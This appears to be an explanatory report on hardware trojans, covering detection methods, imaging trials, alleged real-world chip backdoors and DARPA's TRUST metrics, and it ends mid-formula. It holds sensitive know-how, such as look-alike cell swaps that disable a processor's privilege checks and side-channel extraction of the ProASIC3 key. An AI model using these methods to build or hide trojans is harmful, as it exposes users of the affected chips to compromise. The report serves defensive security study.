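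Timing tests have the same problem. An extra gate or connection slows the signals on the wires it touches, and testers can measure such delays by raising the clock speed until a result arrives too late. Tehranipoor (2015), in *Design-for-Hardware-Trust Techniques, Detection Strategies and Metrics for Hardware Trojans*, reported that this works on FPGAs, with software that separates the small delays a trojan causes from those caused by process variation. A2 delays its wire by an average of 1.2 picoseconds in a clock period of about 4,000 picoseconds, which Yang and colleagues consider practically impossible to measure.

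Fingerprinting also depends on inspecting the first few chips. If the foundry has altered the masks, every chip in the batch contains the same trojan, so the chips will match one another. Becker and colleagues pointed out that if inspectors can't see their dopant trojan, they can't certify any chip as clean and have nothing to compare the others against. If the trojan is visible, inspectors will find it in the first few chips and won't need the fingerprint. Fingerprinting is most useful against a foundry that alters only some of the chips, because inspectors could easily pick a few clean ones by chance.

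### Testing without a clean chip

For these reasons, researchers have tried to detect trojans without a clean chip for comparison. One method uses the designer's predictions as the reference. *LASCA* (2020) trains a neural network to relate the delays predicted by design software to those measured on the finished chip, so that the network learns the effect of process variation. In simulation, it detected close to 90% of trojans. Another method compares a chip with itself at different times. This removes the effect of process variation, because the chip's peculiarities are present in every recording, but it works only if the trojan's activity changes during the test.

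Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, follow the second approach. They loaded an AES encryption circuit onto one FPGA, held an electromagnetic probe over it and recorded its emissions while it encrypted 1,000 different inputs. Software turns each recording into a picture of its energy at different times and frequencies. An image-recognition neural network reduces the picture to 512 numbers, and further statistical processing reduces these to one. A clustering program tests whether the 1,000 results form one group or two. Two distinct groups suggest that something in the circuit switched on partway through.

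In tests, the method flagged all four trojans, which were based on examples from the Trust-Hub collection, and cleared the one clean circuit.

| Circuit | What sets the trojan off | Effect | Recordings in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 0% |
| Trojan 1 | A sequence of inputs, after which it stays on | Leaks the key | 49.6% |
| Trojan 2 | As trojan 1, but active in two separate periods | Leaks the key | 39.8% |
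| Trojan 3 | One input value | Turns encryption off | 21.1% |
| Trojan 4 | Any of several input values | Turns encryption off | 35.3% |

Five circuits on one board are too few to give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. A more serious limitation is that the researchers knew the triggers and included them in the test. Tahghigh and Salmani note that a triggered trojan may show up in only 2% to 5% of recordings, but they treat a chip as suspicious only if the second group makes up at least 20%. Trojan 3 barely reached that threshold, even though the paper reports that it was active in only 106 of the 1,000 encryptions, or about 11%. Roughly half of its group must therefore have been ordinary recordings that the program sorted wrongly, and without that error the group would have fallen below the threshold. A trojan that waits for an unknown 64-bit value would almost certainly stay inactive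 throughout the test, and the chip would pass. Becker's random number generator would also pass, because it behaves the same way all the time.

So a buyer without a clean chip still has to set the trojan off. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for processors bought ready-made, with no access to the design. The buyer knows the instruction set (the list of commands the processor carries out) and can often find an open-source processor that uses the same one. Events that are rare in the open-source processor, such as a memory access at a misaligned address, are likely to be rare in the bought one too, and an attacker may well have used them to build a trigger.

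The team ran benchmark programs on a simulation of mor1kx Cappuccino, an open-source processor, and listed the signals that seldom changed. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then described the event behind each signal and wrote a short program to trigger it. If the program failed to compile or the event didn't occur, the system sent the model an error report and had it try again. The team ran the finished programs on simulations of two other open-source processors, which stood in for bought chips.

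On Marocchino, which has the same instruction set but a different internal design, the programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events, or 83%. The share ranged from 79% in the parts that fetch instructions and access memory to 100% in the part that decodes instructions. On the smaller PicoRV32, whose instruction set is similar, the programs caused 86 of 101, or 85%. They covered from about 60% to nearly 100% of the triggers that need several events together, depending on the part of the processor.

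These figures count events, and the team didn't place any trojans in manufactured chips. The rarest events counted include any signal that takes its less common value in up to 5% of cycles. An attacker would consider that frequent, although some of the combinations were far rarer. The method also assumes that the attacker built the trigger from events of this kind. A particular 64-bit number in a register is not such an event, because a processor handles it like any other number, and causing page faults and cache misses won't produce it.

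One event on Hasan and colleagues' list is the detection of a signed overflow or a division by zero. A2 used the division-by-zero signal as its trigger in a processor from the same family. COVERT counts the event as covered once a program makes the signal switch more often than an empty program does, but A2 triggers only after several switches in quick succession. The language model tended to write small loops, so one of its programs might well have triggered A2 by accident. The tester would have found out only by checking whether an ordinary program had gained supervisor rights.

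## Photographing four chips to find altered cells

A photograph of a chip's circuitry can reveal a trojan that never switches on. The inspector compares the picture with the designer's layout file to find gates that differ. Specialists understand the technique well, but hardly anyone had published a complete trial with its images and files before 2023. That year, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested it on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. A red team planted changes, and a blue team tried to find them without knowing what or where they were.

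### Altering the drawing instead of the chip

The chips came from Thorben Moos's doctoral research, so the team had the original layout files as well as the chips themselves. A foundry had made them with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. These are generations of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means smaller transistors.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that Moos changed the layout files because nobody can add a gate to a finished chip. Comparing a chip with its layout file works the same way whichever of them has changed. Moos made ten changes at random positions in each file. Four replaced a working cell with a filler cell, which contains no logic and only closes a gap, so it looked to the blue team as if the foundry had added a cell to the chip. The other six changed the type of a logic cell, as if the foundry had replaced one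 cell with another.

The standard cells lie at the bottom of a chip, beneath the layers of wiring, so the blue team photographed them from the back. It milled off some of the silicon, etched away more with choline hydroxide and took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons to show far finer detail than light can. The pictures show each cell's contacts as bright dots. Contacts, also called vias, are small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring.

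Lining up the pictures with the layout file was difficult. Software joined the pictures into one large image, which was mirrored because they were taken from the back, and slightly distorted by small errors in the joins. After correcting for this, the software could cut out each cell and attach the layout file's label for that position.

The blue team then checked for added and replaced cells. Filler cells have no contacts, so bright dots where a filler cell belonged suggested that a cell had been added. To find replaced cells, the program took one cell of each type as a template and compared it with all the others that had the same label. If whole pictures were too similar to tell apart, it compared only the patterns of contacts. The templates came from the suspect chip itself, so the blue team didn't need a second chip known to be clean, only the designer's layout file.

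| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 cells, about one in 6,600. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a hair can hide a whole row of cells. Puschner said the results gave grounds for "cautious optimism". The team expected better results with a clean room, a microscope built for chips and improved software.

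An engineer could go through the 367 flagged cells on the 28 nm chip by hand and pick out the seven real changes, but the three missed cells weren't on that list. The trial also had only six replaced cells per chip, which is too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. A method that catches 60% of replaced cells would still find all six about one time in twenty.

The planted changes were stand-ins that did nothing useful for an attacker. A working trojan often needs many cells, and finding one of them is enough to reject the chip. If each replaced cell independently had a 50% chance of escaping detection, ten would all escape only about once in a thousand attempts. But the red team picked its cells at random, while an attacker who knew which cells the software confuses could choose only those.

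### Cells with the same pattern of contacts

Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same pictures in 2026 to find out why the blue team had missed three cells. A better microscope would solve the problem if the pictures were too poor, but it would help much less if the cells looked alike.

Their method ignores most of the picture and keeps only the positions of the contacts. For each type of cell, it lines up 50 examples and retains the contacts that appear in most of them, which removes specks and noise. It then lays the pattern of one type over that of another and shifts it until as many contacts as possible match. Two contacts match if the distance between them is less than half the smallest spacing that the process allows. The similarity score is

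similarity = matched contacts ÷ (matched contacts + unmatched contacts in either cell)

where each matched pair counts once. The paper's example compares two versions of an OR gate. Twelve contacts match. Two more exist in only one of the cells, and another two, one from each cell, are too far apart to match. That makes 12 out of 16, or a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical.

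To search for trojans, the program checks whether another cell type matches the image better than the one named in the layout file. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. It also cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm, though they rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm it raised over 5,000 false alarms, compared with 6 for the older method, because it mistook bright blemishes for contacts. The two methods make different mistakes, so Dorschel and colleagues suggest using them together. This second search wasn't blind, since Moos, who had planted the changes, co-wrote the paper.

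The team then looked for the swaps a careful attacker would choose. It scored every pair of cells that have different functions but the same width, so that one fits in the other's place.

| Process | Average score | Pairs with a score of 1 | Most similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | XOR and XNOR |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | Tie-high and tie-low |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Inverter and buffer |

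The two cells in each of the seven identical pairs have opposite functions. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. An inverter reverses its input, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. A tie-high cell always outputs 1, and a tie-low cell always outputs 0. Swapping one cell for the other inverts the output without moving any contacts.

The five pairs at 28 nm involve nine types of cell, and the chip in the trial has about 9,600 cells of these types, so an attacker would have had plenty of places to choose from. When the researchers treated every cell in these pairs as swapped, their method missed a large share of the swaps. It did much better from the sixth most similar pair onwards, even though the cells in that pair have nearly the same pattern.

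So the poor pictures were only part of the problem. Better pictures would reduce the noise, but they can't show a difference in contact positions where none exists. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse at still smaller processes, because tighter packing makes cells more regular. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from four cell libraries, only one of them at 28 nm.

### A processor without privilege checks

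To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, the team laid out Ibex, an open-source processor, using the 65 nm and 28 nm libraries. Before an instruction accesses protected memory, a small piece of logic in Ibex checks whether the running program is allowed to do so. Swapping three XNOR and XOR cells in the 65 nm layout made this check always pass, as did swapping two inverters and buffers in the 28 nm layout. Any program could then read the keys and passwords that the operating system protects. The wiring did not change, because the swapped cells connect to it at the same points.

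The team did this only in layout files and simulations, so it had no altered processors to photograph. It relied on the 2023 pictures to show how the same cells look in silicon. The 28 nm version is more convincing because no pair in the 65 nm library is perfectly identical.

Because this trojan has no trigger, a tester can also catch it easily by running an ordinary program that tries to read protected memory and seeing that it succeeds. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a version with a trigger would need significantly more swapped cells. Each extra swap would have to come from the short list of look-alikes to stay hidden, so their demonstration does not show whether an attacker could build a complete triggered trojan this way.

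They also limit their claim to the kind of image they used. Sharper images or images that show dopants might distinguish some of the pairs, although they expect uniform dopant images of a whole chip to be expensive. Grinding down from the front to expose the lowest layer of wiring would help distinguish some similar cells, but it would hardly help with the opposites, because their connections are in the same places in that layer too.

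The team's proposed remedy has much less overhead. A designer can tell the layout software not to use the nine look-alike cell types. When the team did this for the 28 nm processor, area grew by 0.013%, power use grew by 0.022%, and timing worsened by 0.047%. An attacker can still insert a banned cell, but the swap becomes visible because no cell in the original design looks like it. Someone has to analyse each library only once to draw up the list. Foundries could also solve the problem at its source by giving every cell type its own pattern of contacts.

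Comparing photographs of a chip with its layout file assumes that the foundry's cell library is trustworthy. In *LIB-TRAP*, Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) simulated a foundry that gives its customers a buffer cell with an extra transistor. The transistor's input is connected to ground, so the cell works normally and the customer unknowingly builds it into the design. During manufacture, the foundry connects that input to a nearby wire, which can then force the cell's output to 1. Most of the trojan is in the layout file that the inspector trusts, so the chip would differ from the file only in the changed connections.

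### Making dopants visible

The pictures in the 2023 trial show contacts and the insulating trenches between transistors. The dopant trojan from the previous section changes neither, so this search would miss it. In his slides on that trojan, Becker (2013) stated that imaging could reliably detect only the metal, the polysilicon that forms the transistors' gates, and the outlines of the areas where transistors lie.

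A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can tell the dopants apart after all. They polished a chip down to its contacts and compared how bright each one looked. The microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, which leaves the surface positively charged unless electrons flow in from the silicon below. A contact on a large conducting region gets many replacement electrons and looks bright. A contact on a small region stays charged and pulls some escaping electrons back before they reach the detector, so it looks darker. The size of the region depends on the dopants, because current can't flow freely across a boundary between the two types.

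The chip contained 100 cells in ten configurations that differed only in their dopants. It was meant to hide a circuit from competitors and works on the same principle as the trojan. The configurations looked almost the same under an optical microscope, but the electron microscope distinguished all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

This weakens Becker's argument that inspectors could never certify a chip as clean, though certification takes more work. The inspector has to photograph the contact layer as well as the wiring, and telling all four combinations apart takes four times the magnification, which means up to 16 times as many pictures. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an AES circuit of 15,000 gates needs 77 pictures at the lower magnification, so it would need up to about 1,200 at the higher one. Their chip was made in a 180 nm process, with much larger features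 than any of the four chips in the 2023 trial.

### What one destroyed chip proves about the others

Inspecting a chip this way destroys it. But if the foundry used the same masks and process steps for the whole batch, finding no alterations in one chip is enough to show that the others are unaltered too.

The buyer usually can't confirm that condition. A dishonest foundry could print some wafers with a second set of masks or give them a different dose of dopants. One mask may also carry many copies of a small chip, and an attacker could alter just one of them. Someone could also swap chips in transit, one of the threats that Puschner and colleagues set out to address.

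In such cases the buyer has to rely on sampling. If a share *p* of a large batch is altered, a random sample of *n* chips contains none of the altered ones with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one chip in a hundred is altered, a sample of ten will include no altered chips 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the buyer must destroy 299 chips. If each took 40 hours of imaging and computing, as the 28 nm chip did, the work would occupy one microscope for about 16 months. If the attacker alters only one chip in 10,000, perhaps those meant for a particular customer, the buyer must destroy about 30,000. Even these figures assume that the inspection never misses a trojan and that the attacker can't guess which chips will go to the laboratory.

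Most organisations rely on functional checks and standard test connections instead of photographing their chips. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, a 2026 paper on screening chips in bulk, attributes this to the cost of equipment and skilled staff and the time each chip takes.

### X-rays that leave the chip whole

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so an inspector could in principle use them to check every chip without ruining it. The sharpest images come from a technique called ptychography. A narrow beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each step, and a computer reconstructs the image from these recordings. Repeating the scan at different angles gives a three-dimensional image. The beam normally has to come from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces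 very intense X-rays.

Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used this method in 2017 to show all the connections in part of an Intel processor. They had to cut a tiny piece out of the chip so that the beam could reach it from all sides. The institute's *3d imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes how they later avoided this cutting by tilting the axis on which the sample turns. They could then mount a whole chip made with a 16 nm process and image a circle 40 micrometres across, about half the width of a human hair, at a resolution of 18.9 nm.

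Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) report in *Chip Scan* that the circle took 60 hours to scan. At the same rate, the 28 nm chip from the blind trial would take more than five years, compared with 36 hours under the electron microscope. Like Moos, the group put a false pattern into the layout file, and software found the mismatch when it compared the file with the X-ray images. They calculated that better X-ray sources and optics could together supply 10,000 times as much usable radiation. A scan of one square millimetre at 50 nm resolution would then take less than 30 hours, though 50 nm is too coarse for the finest wires in a 16 nm chip. They also proposed identifying dopants by the X-rays that atoms emit in response to the beam.

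Resolution and speed have both improved since. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nm in 2024, but on a piece less than 5 micrometres wide cut from a chip. The US Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* announced a microscope in April 2026 that resolves details under 10 nm and works 20 times faster than its predecessor. *BeST* (2026) describes imaging part of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg, with pixels 8.8 nm wide. The chip first had to be thinned from the back.

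Few buyers can send every delivery to a synchrotron, so laboratory instruments matter more for routine checks. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) describe an X-ray instrument they built at NIST around an electron microscope. The microscope's beam produces X-rays when it strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip. A new detector cut the time to scan an area of about 25 by 10 micrometres from about 240 hours to just over 10. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, enough to show the 160 nm wires in a chip made with a 130 nm process. But they had thinned the chip to a few micrometres and coated it with the platinum, so nobody could install it afterwards.

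Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the industry has no good way to image chips quickly, in-house and without damaging them at resolutions finer than 500 nm. The average cell on the 28 nm chip in the blind trial is about 800 nm across, so at 500 nm its contacts would blur together.

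## Alleged backdoors in real chips

Researchers built all the trojans described so far, either to demonstrate an attack or to test a detection method. Accusations about hardware in use are much rarer. The best documented one concerns the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the American company Actel designed in 2002 and launched in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Microsemi later bought Actel. Manufacturers put the chip in military and aerospace equipment, including the Boeing 787.

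### A hidden function in the ProASIC3

An FPGA's configuration is the customer's circuit design, so anyone who can read it can copy the product or study it for weaknesses. Many FPGAs load their configuration from a separate memory at every power-up, and a thief can intercept it on the way. The ProASIC3 instead stores its configuration permanently on the chip. Actel told customers that nobody could read it back through the test port or by any other method, because the chip had no circuitry for doing so.

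Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported finding a backdoor in an Actel chip. They started from the JTAG port, a standard connection that factories use to test chips and customers use to program them. A command goes into one register, and any data for it go into another. Actel kept the commands secret, but its free design software writes programming files that contain many of them, along with readable variable names. The researchers learned the ordinary commands from these files, then tried the other possible commands and measured the length of the data register each one selected. A length of one bit suggests that a command is unused. Many undocumented commands selected longer registers, so they evidently had some function.

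To find out what these commands did, the researchers measured the chip's power use while it carried them out. One function required a 128-bit key, and the designers had taken unusual care to stop that key from leaking through the power supply. With an ordinary oscilloscope, the researchers would have seen a difference only after guessing 32 consecutive bits correctly. Each guess needed about 15 seconds of averaging, so trying all 2³² combinations would have taken about 2,000 years. They instead built a sensor that removes most of the noise by subtracting a slightly delayed copy of the power signal from the signal itself and measuring only a very narrow band of frequencies. According to slides from their conference talk, extracting the key took 32 hours.

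With the key, Skorobogatov and Woods could change registers that had been read-only and reprogram protected memory. According to their slides, they also had to work out what individual control bits did before they could read out the customer's design. They found the same key in every ProASIC3 and in three related product families. Since the function is part of the silicon, Microsemi couldn't remove it from chips it had already sold.

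An attacker normally needs physical access to the port, although the two researchers warned that equipment connecting the port to a network could be attacked remotely. They also extracted a complete configuration in a week without the hidden function, using the chip's encryption key and its command for verifying stored data. The error in the manufacturer's description of the chip may have been more troubling for customers.

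### Who put it there, and why

A draft of the paper became public by accident on 28 May 2012, and news reports soon claimed that Chinese manufacturers had put a backdoor in an American military chip. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies that the researchers said this. But the same page reproduces a letter to government officials that describes the chip as manufactured in China and the backdoor as "inserted by the manufacturer". A reader could easily have taken "the manufacturer" to mean the factory, but the paper names Actel.

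Microsemi replied on 31 May that the chip had "no designed feature" for getting around the customer's security, as Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012) reports. It described the function as an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, and said the facility was disabled in every chip it shipped. It also complained that it couldn't check the findings because the researchers hadn't supplied the technical details.

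The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced more of the exchange in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). Microsemi said that nobody could enter the test mode on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode, and that customers could choose a setting that blocked access even with the passcode. The researchers replied that the passcode protected the test mode only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, which the company hadn't told customers about. They also said that their sensor could extract the passcode and that an attacker could defeat the strictest setting by causing faults in the chip. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface.

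This makes a secret addition by the foundry very unlikely. The researchers had also searched Actel's design software for the name of one of the chip's security fuses and found files describing the key-protected access, which they considered proof that the backdoor was deliberate. The files are good evidence that Actel knew about the key. But according to the slides, nothing in the tools or documentation mentioned reading the design back, so the files don't show what Actel wanted the access for.

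In Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), Robert Graham offered an innocent explanation. He thought Actel had probably bought its JTAG block from another company. Removing test functions from a finished design is expensive, so manufacturers leave them in and restrict the dangerous ones with a key. He thought Actel likely knew about the function and considered it a debugging aid. Graham doubted that a foundry could have added anything so complex, though it might have flipped a bit to re-enable something the designer meant to switch off. In a later post (Errata Security, 2012), he also called Microsemi's reply dishonest because it ignored the central finding that the researchers had read back a configuration the company had said was unreadable.

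The dispute is partly about definitions. Skorobogatov and Woods call a function a backdoor if it gives undocumented access to data that the chip is supposed to protect. The ProASIC3 has a backdoor in that sense, whatever Actel intended. A hardware trojan must also be malicious, and nobody has produced evidence of malice. More study of the circuit would not help much to show intent, because a test engineer and a spy would both want a private way to read and change the chip's contents. The strong protection around the key could likewise be meant to hide a malicious function or to keep attackers out of a legitimate one.

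The researchers concede in their slides that an outsider can't tell a trojan, a backdoor and an undocumented feature apart. Villasenor (2013) points out in *Compromised By Design* that an attacker could exploit this. A designer whose backdoor was discovered could say that it was for testing prototypes and that someone forgot to remove it before production. To disprove that, an investigator would need design records and testimony from the people involved, many of whom may have changed jobs after several years.

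### An extra part on Supermicro's boards

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had fitted tiny spy chips to server hardware from Supermicro, a California company. The alleged victims included Apple and Amazon. In a question to the US Department of Homeland Security, a senator described the allegation as covering more than 30 American companies, with some of the servers in Defense Department data centres and on Navy warships.

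The alleged spy chip was an extra part on a circuit board, and the story did not claim that anyone had altered an existing chip. The BSI would still count it as a hardware trojan. An extra part should be much easier to confirm than a changed transistor, because an inspector can compare the board with its drawings. It might still be hard to see, since the IHP's hidden chips barely showed up on X-ray.

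The companies rejected the story almost at once. Fortune (2018) reports that Apple wrote to Congress to deny the story's general and specific claims, and that Amazon denied the details about its own servers. Supermicro said it had never found a malicious chip in its hardware and that no customer had reported one. DHS told the Senate in a written answer that it had no evidence to support the claims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked anyone with credible intelligence to get in touch, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*.

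Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second story in February 2021. It said the first story had captured only part of a longer chain of events, and described secret American counterintelligence investigations into Supermicro. Supermicro (2021) responded that the government had never contacted it about such investigations and that an outside security firm had examined its products and found no malicious chips. It also quoted the National Security Agency, which could not confirm that the new incident had occurred. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, thought some kind of espionage might have occurred but objected that the new story relied heavily on anonymous and second-hand sources.

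The denials don't settle the matter, because companies have reputations to protect and intelligence agencies can have reasons for keeping quiet. But nobody has publicly shown one of the chips, which is harder to explain if the report is true. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, found the attack plausible but did not believe the report, because if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph would have appeared. This argument fits the operation Bloomberg described, in which dozens of companies had boards they could have examined. It would be weak against an operation that altered a handful of servers for one target.

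### China's questions about the H20

*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) concerns a dispute in which the suspect was the chip's designer. Nvidia had designed the H20, an AI processor, for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and hand over supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely.

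Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer wrote that the chips have no kill switches either, and argued that building them in would give hackers an opening.

Unlike the ProASIC3 claim, the regulator's announcement included no technical evidence for outsiders to check. Nvidia's denial is just as hard to verify. The company would have to show that the processor does nothing beyond its specification, which is the "only if" half of DARPA's problem. A remote shut-off could also be in the software that runs on the chip. Both governments also had an interest in the outcome. American lawmakers wanted some control over where exported chips ended up, and China wanted its companies to depend less on American suppliers.

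### Rare attacks or rare discoveries

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a foundry inserting a trojan into a chip. There is little more public evidence of trojans added by designers. Villasenor wrote in 2013 that there had been no string of publicly disclosed cases of malicious design changes in defence hardware, and ten years later Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no trojan in the wild.

One explanation is that such attacks are rare because they are difficult and risky. Cohen (2007), in *Integrated Circuits Supply Chain Issues in a Global Commercial Market*, told a congressional subcommittee that an attacker needs a motive, the capability, an opportunity and confidence of success. A foundry employee may have the opportunity but lack the other three. Working out a chip's functions from its layout is slow and expensive, as Villasenor notes, and most copies of a mass-produced chip go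 to buyers who don't interest a spy. A foundry would also risk losing its customers if one of them discovered the change. Attackers also have cheaper options. Schneier doubted the Supermicro story partly because there are easier and less conspicuous ways to put backdoors into network equipment, and Villasenor, who regards tampered chips as inevitable, still calls software the bigger vulnerability.

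The other explanation is that trojans exist but hardly anyone finds them, or that those who do keep quiet. Cohen, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, compared tampering with counterfeiting. Buyers usually discover a fake chip because it fails, so a well-made one may pass as good. The Defense Department once randomly tested parts from a Florida supplier and found that about 20% were counterfeit or otherwise not as specified. This shows that bad parts can get through military purchasing, but people usually sell them for money. Cohen also said that the institute had identified "plausible instances" of real threats to chips, but that the details could not be discussed in public. Bloomberg's second story also depends on officials having known of an attack and kept it secret. Secrecy could explain the lack of public cases, but that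 lack is equally consistent with there being no cases at all.

The number of known cases can't show how common compromised chip designs are without knowing roughly how many chips people have examined. Suppose laboratories had inspected 1,000 randomly chosen designs with a method that never misses a trojan, and had found none. The true share of compromised designs could still be 0.3%, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. Villasenor puts the number of new designs at more than 5,000 a year, so 0.3% would be about 15 a year.

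The ProASIC3 gives some support to both explanations. Customers had been buying the chip for years when two researchers scanned it in about two weeks and found a function that its manufacturer had said wasn't there, so few people can have looked very hard. The function also let anyone who extracted the key read and rewrite the chip. That is much of what a spy would want from a trojan, and it didn't require tampering with a factory.

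## DARPA's TRUST and IRIS programs

In 2008, four years before the dispute over the ProASIC3, DARPA warned that FPGAs may contain "private" functions that vendors don't reveal to ordinary users and that someone could use for unintended purposes. The agency had recently started TRUST, a program to develop ways of checking chips designed or made by untrusted parties. In 2010 it added IRIS, for chips whose design the buyer has never seen.

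The military could already pay a company to take a chip apart and describe its contents, but that might take six months. Dean Collins, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran TRUST, wanted something much faster. Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* reports that the eventual aim was to give military buyers a number for how far they could trust a chip, to weigh alongside its cost and availability.

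### Three tasks and four kinds of team

TRUST began in 2007 with three tasks. One was to check the design of an ASIC, a chip made for one fixed purpose, when the design software or some ready-made blocks might be corrupt. DARPA thought this might be the most challenging task because of the "if and only if" problem. Another was to check an ASIC made by an untrusted foundry. The third concerned FPGAs, where an attacker could alter the bitstream, the file that configures the chip, before or after it was loaded.

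All three tasks assume that the design is trustworthy at some point, from as early as the specification to as late as the finished layout file, as Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008) explain in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*. Untrusted parties then handle the design, and a trusted party compares what they return with the trusted version. For the foundry task, this meant taking a single chip apart layer by layer, reconstructing its circuit and comparing the result with the layout file. The comparison also had to ignore harmless differences, because foundries routinely adjust the metal layers so that they polish evenly.

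The main obstacle with FPGAs was that vendors don't fully document their bitstream formats. Luna Innovations, one of the contractors, wrote software that turns a bitstream back into a netlist, then uses simulation and mathematical proof to compare it with the designer's source code. Graf, Harper and Lerner report in *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* that the software either proves that the bitstream does what the source code specifies and nothing else, or lists the features that don't match. They did not try to check the FPGA's own silicon, so this tool would not have found the hidden function in the ProASIC3.

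DARPA had different organisations plant the trojans, search for them and score the results. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute produced the test chips and design files, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked out the scoring. Raytheon, Luna and other contractors developed the detection methods. The separation wasn't complete, because DARPA also listed the Information Sciences Institute in the group that examined chips with X-rays. IARPA's TrojAI program later set up a similar contest for neural networks.

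### What a false-alarm rate means for a whole chip

DARPA asked the contractors to find any change to the design, whether or not it looked like a trojan, so they didn't have to guess what an attacker might want. The scorers counted individual transistors and wires. The detection rate is the share of changed transistors that a method finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged ones that it flags.

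Wilt and colleagues set out the targets for the first of three one-year phases. The later targets in the table come from Tatum's (2015) master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program*. The last column shows the number of false flags to expect on a clean chip, which is the number of transistors multiplied by the highest permitted false-alarm rate.

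| Phase | Transistors examined | Hours allowed | Changed transistors to find | Highest false-alarm rate | False flags on a clean chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 480 | 80% (ASIC design) or 90% (foundry and FPGA) | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 million | 240 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 million | 120 | 99% | 1 in 1 million | 50 |

Tatum lists only the 80% target for the first phase, so the later figures may also apply to the design task alone.

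The chip grows 500-fold between the first phase and the third, but the number of false flags halves, so an engineer would have a list short enough to check by hand in every phase. The pace rises much more than the chip size, from about 200 transistors an hour to more than 400,000.

Large commercial chips already had a billion transistors when the program began. At the first-phase rate, a clean chip of that size would produce a million false flags, which would take one engineer about eight working years to review at a minute each. The third-phase rate would reduce the number of flags to 1,000, but examining the chip at the third-phase pace would take 100 days.

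A buyer can't reject every chip with a flag, because practically every clean chip would have some, but an unusually high number of flags might reveal a trojan. If false alarms occur independently, a clean first-phase chip will usually have between 80 and 120 flags. Collins told Defense One that an attacker could do "very interesting things" with 1,000 extra transistors. A method that finds 90% of them would add 900 flags, which would be obvious. On a clean chip with a billion transistors, however, the first-phase rate would usually produce roughly 998,000 to 1,002,000 flags, so an extra 900 would not stand out. At the third-phase rates, the same trojan would be obvious again, since it would nearly double the expected 1,000 flags. A trojan of two or three transistors would never noticeably change the count, so somebody would have to examine each flag.

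### How many transistors the red team has to plant

A contractor who finds every planted transistor may just have been lucky, especially if there were only a few. Suppose the red team changes *n* transistors and the contractor finds them all. The scorers' formula then gives the confidence that the method's true detection rate is above *p* as

1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹

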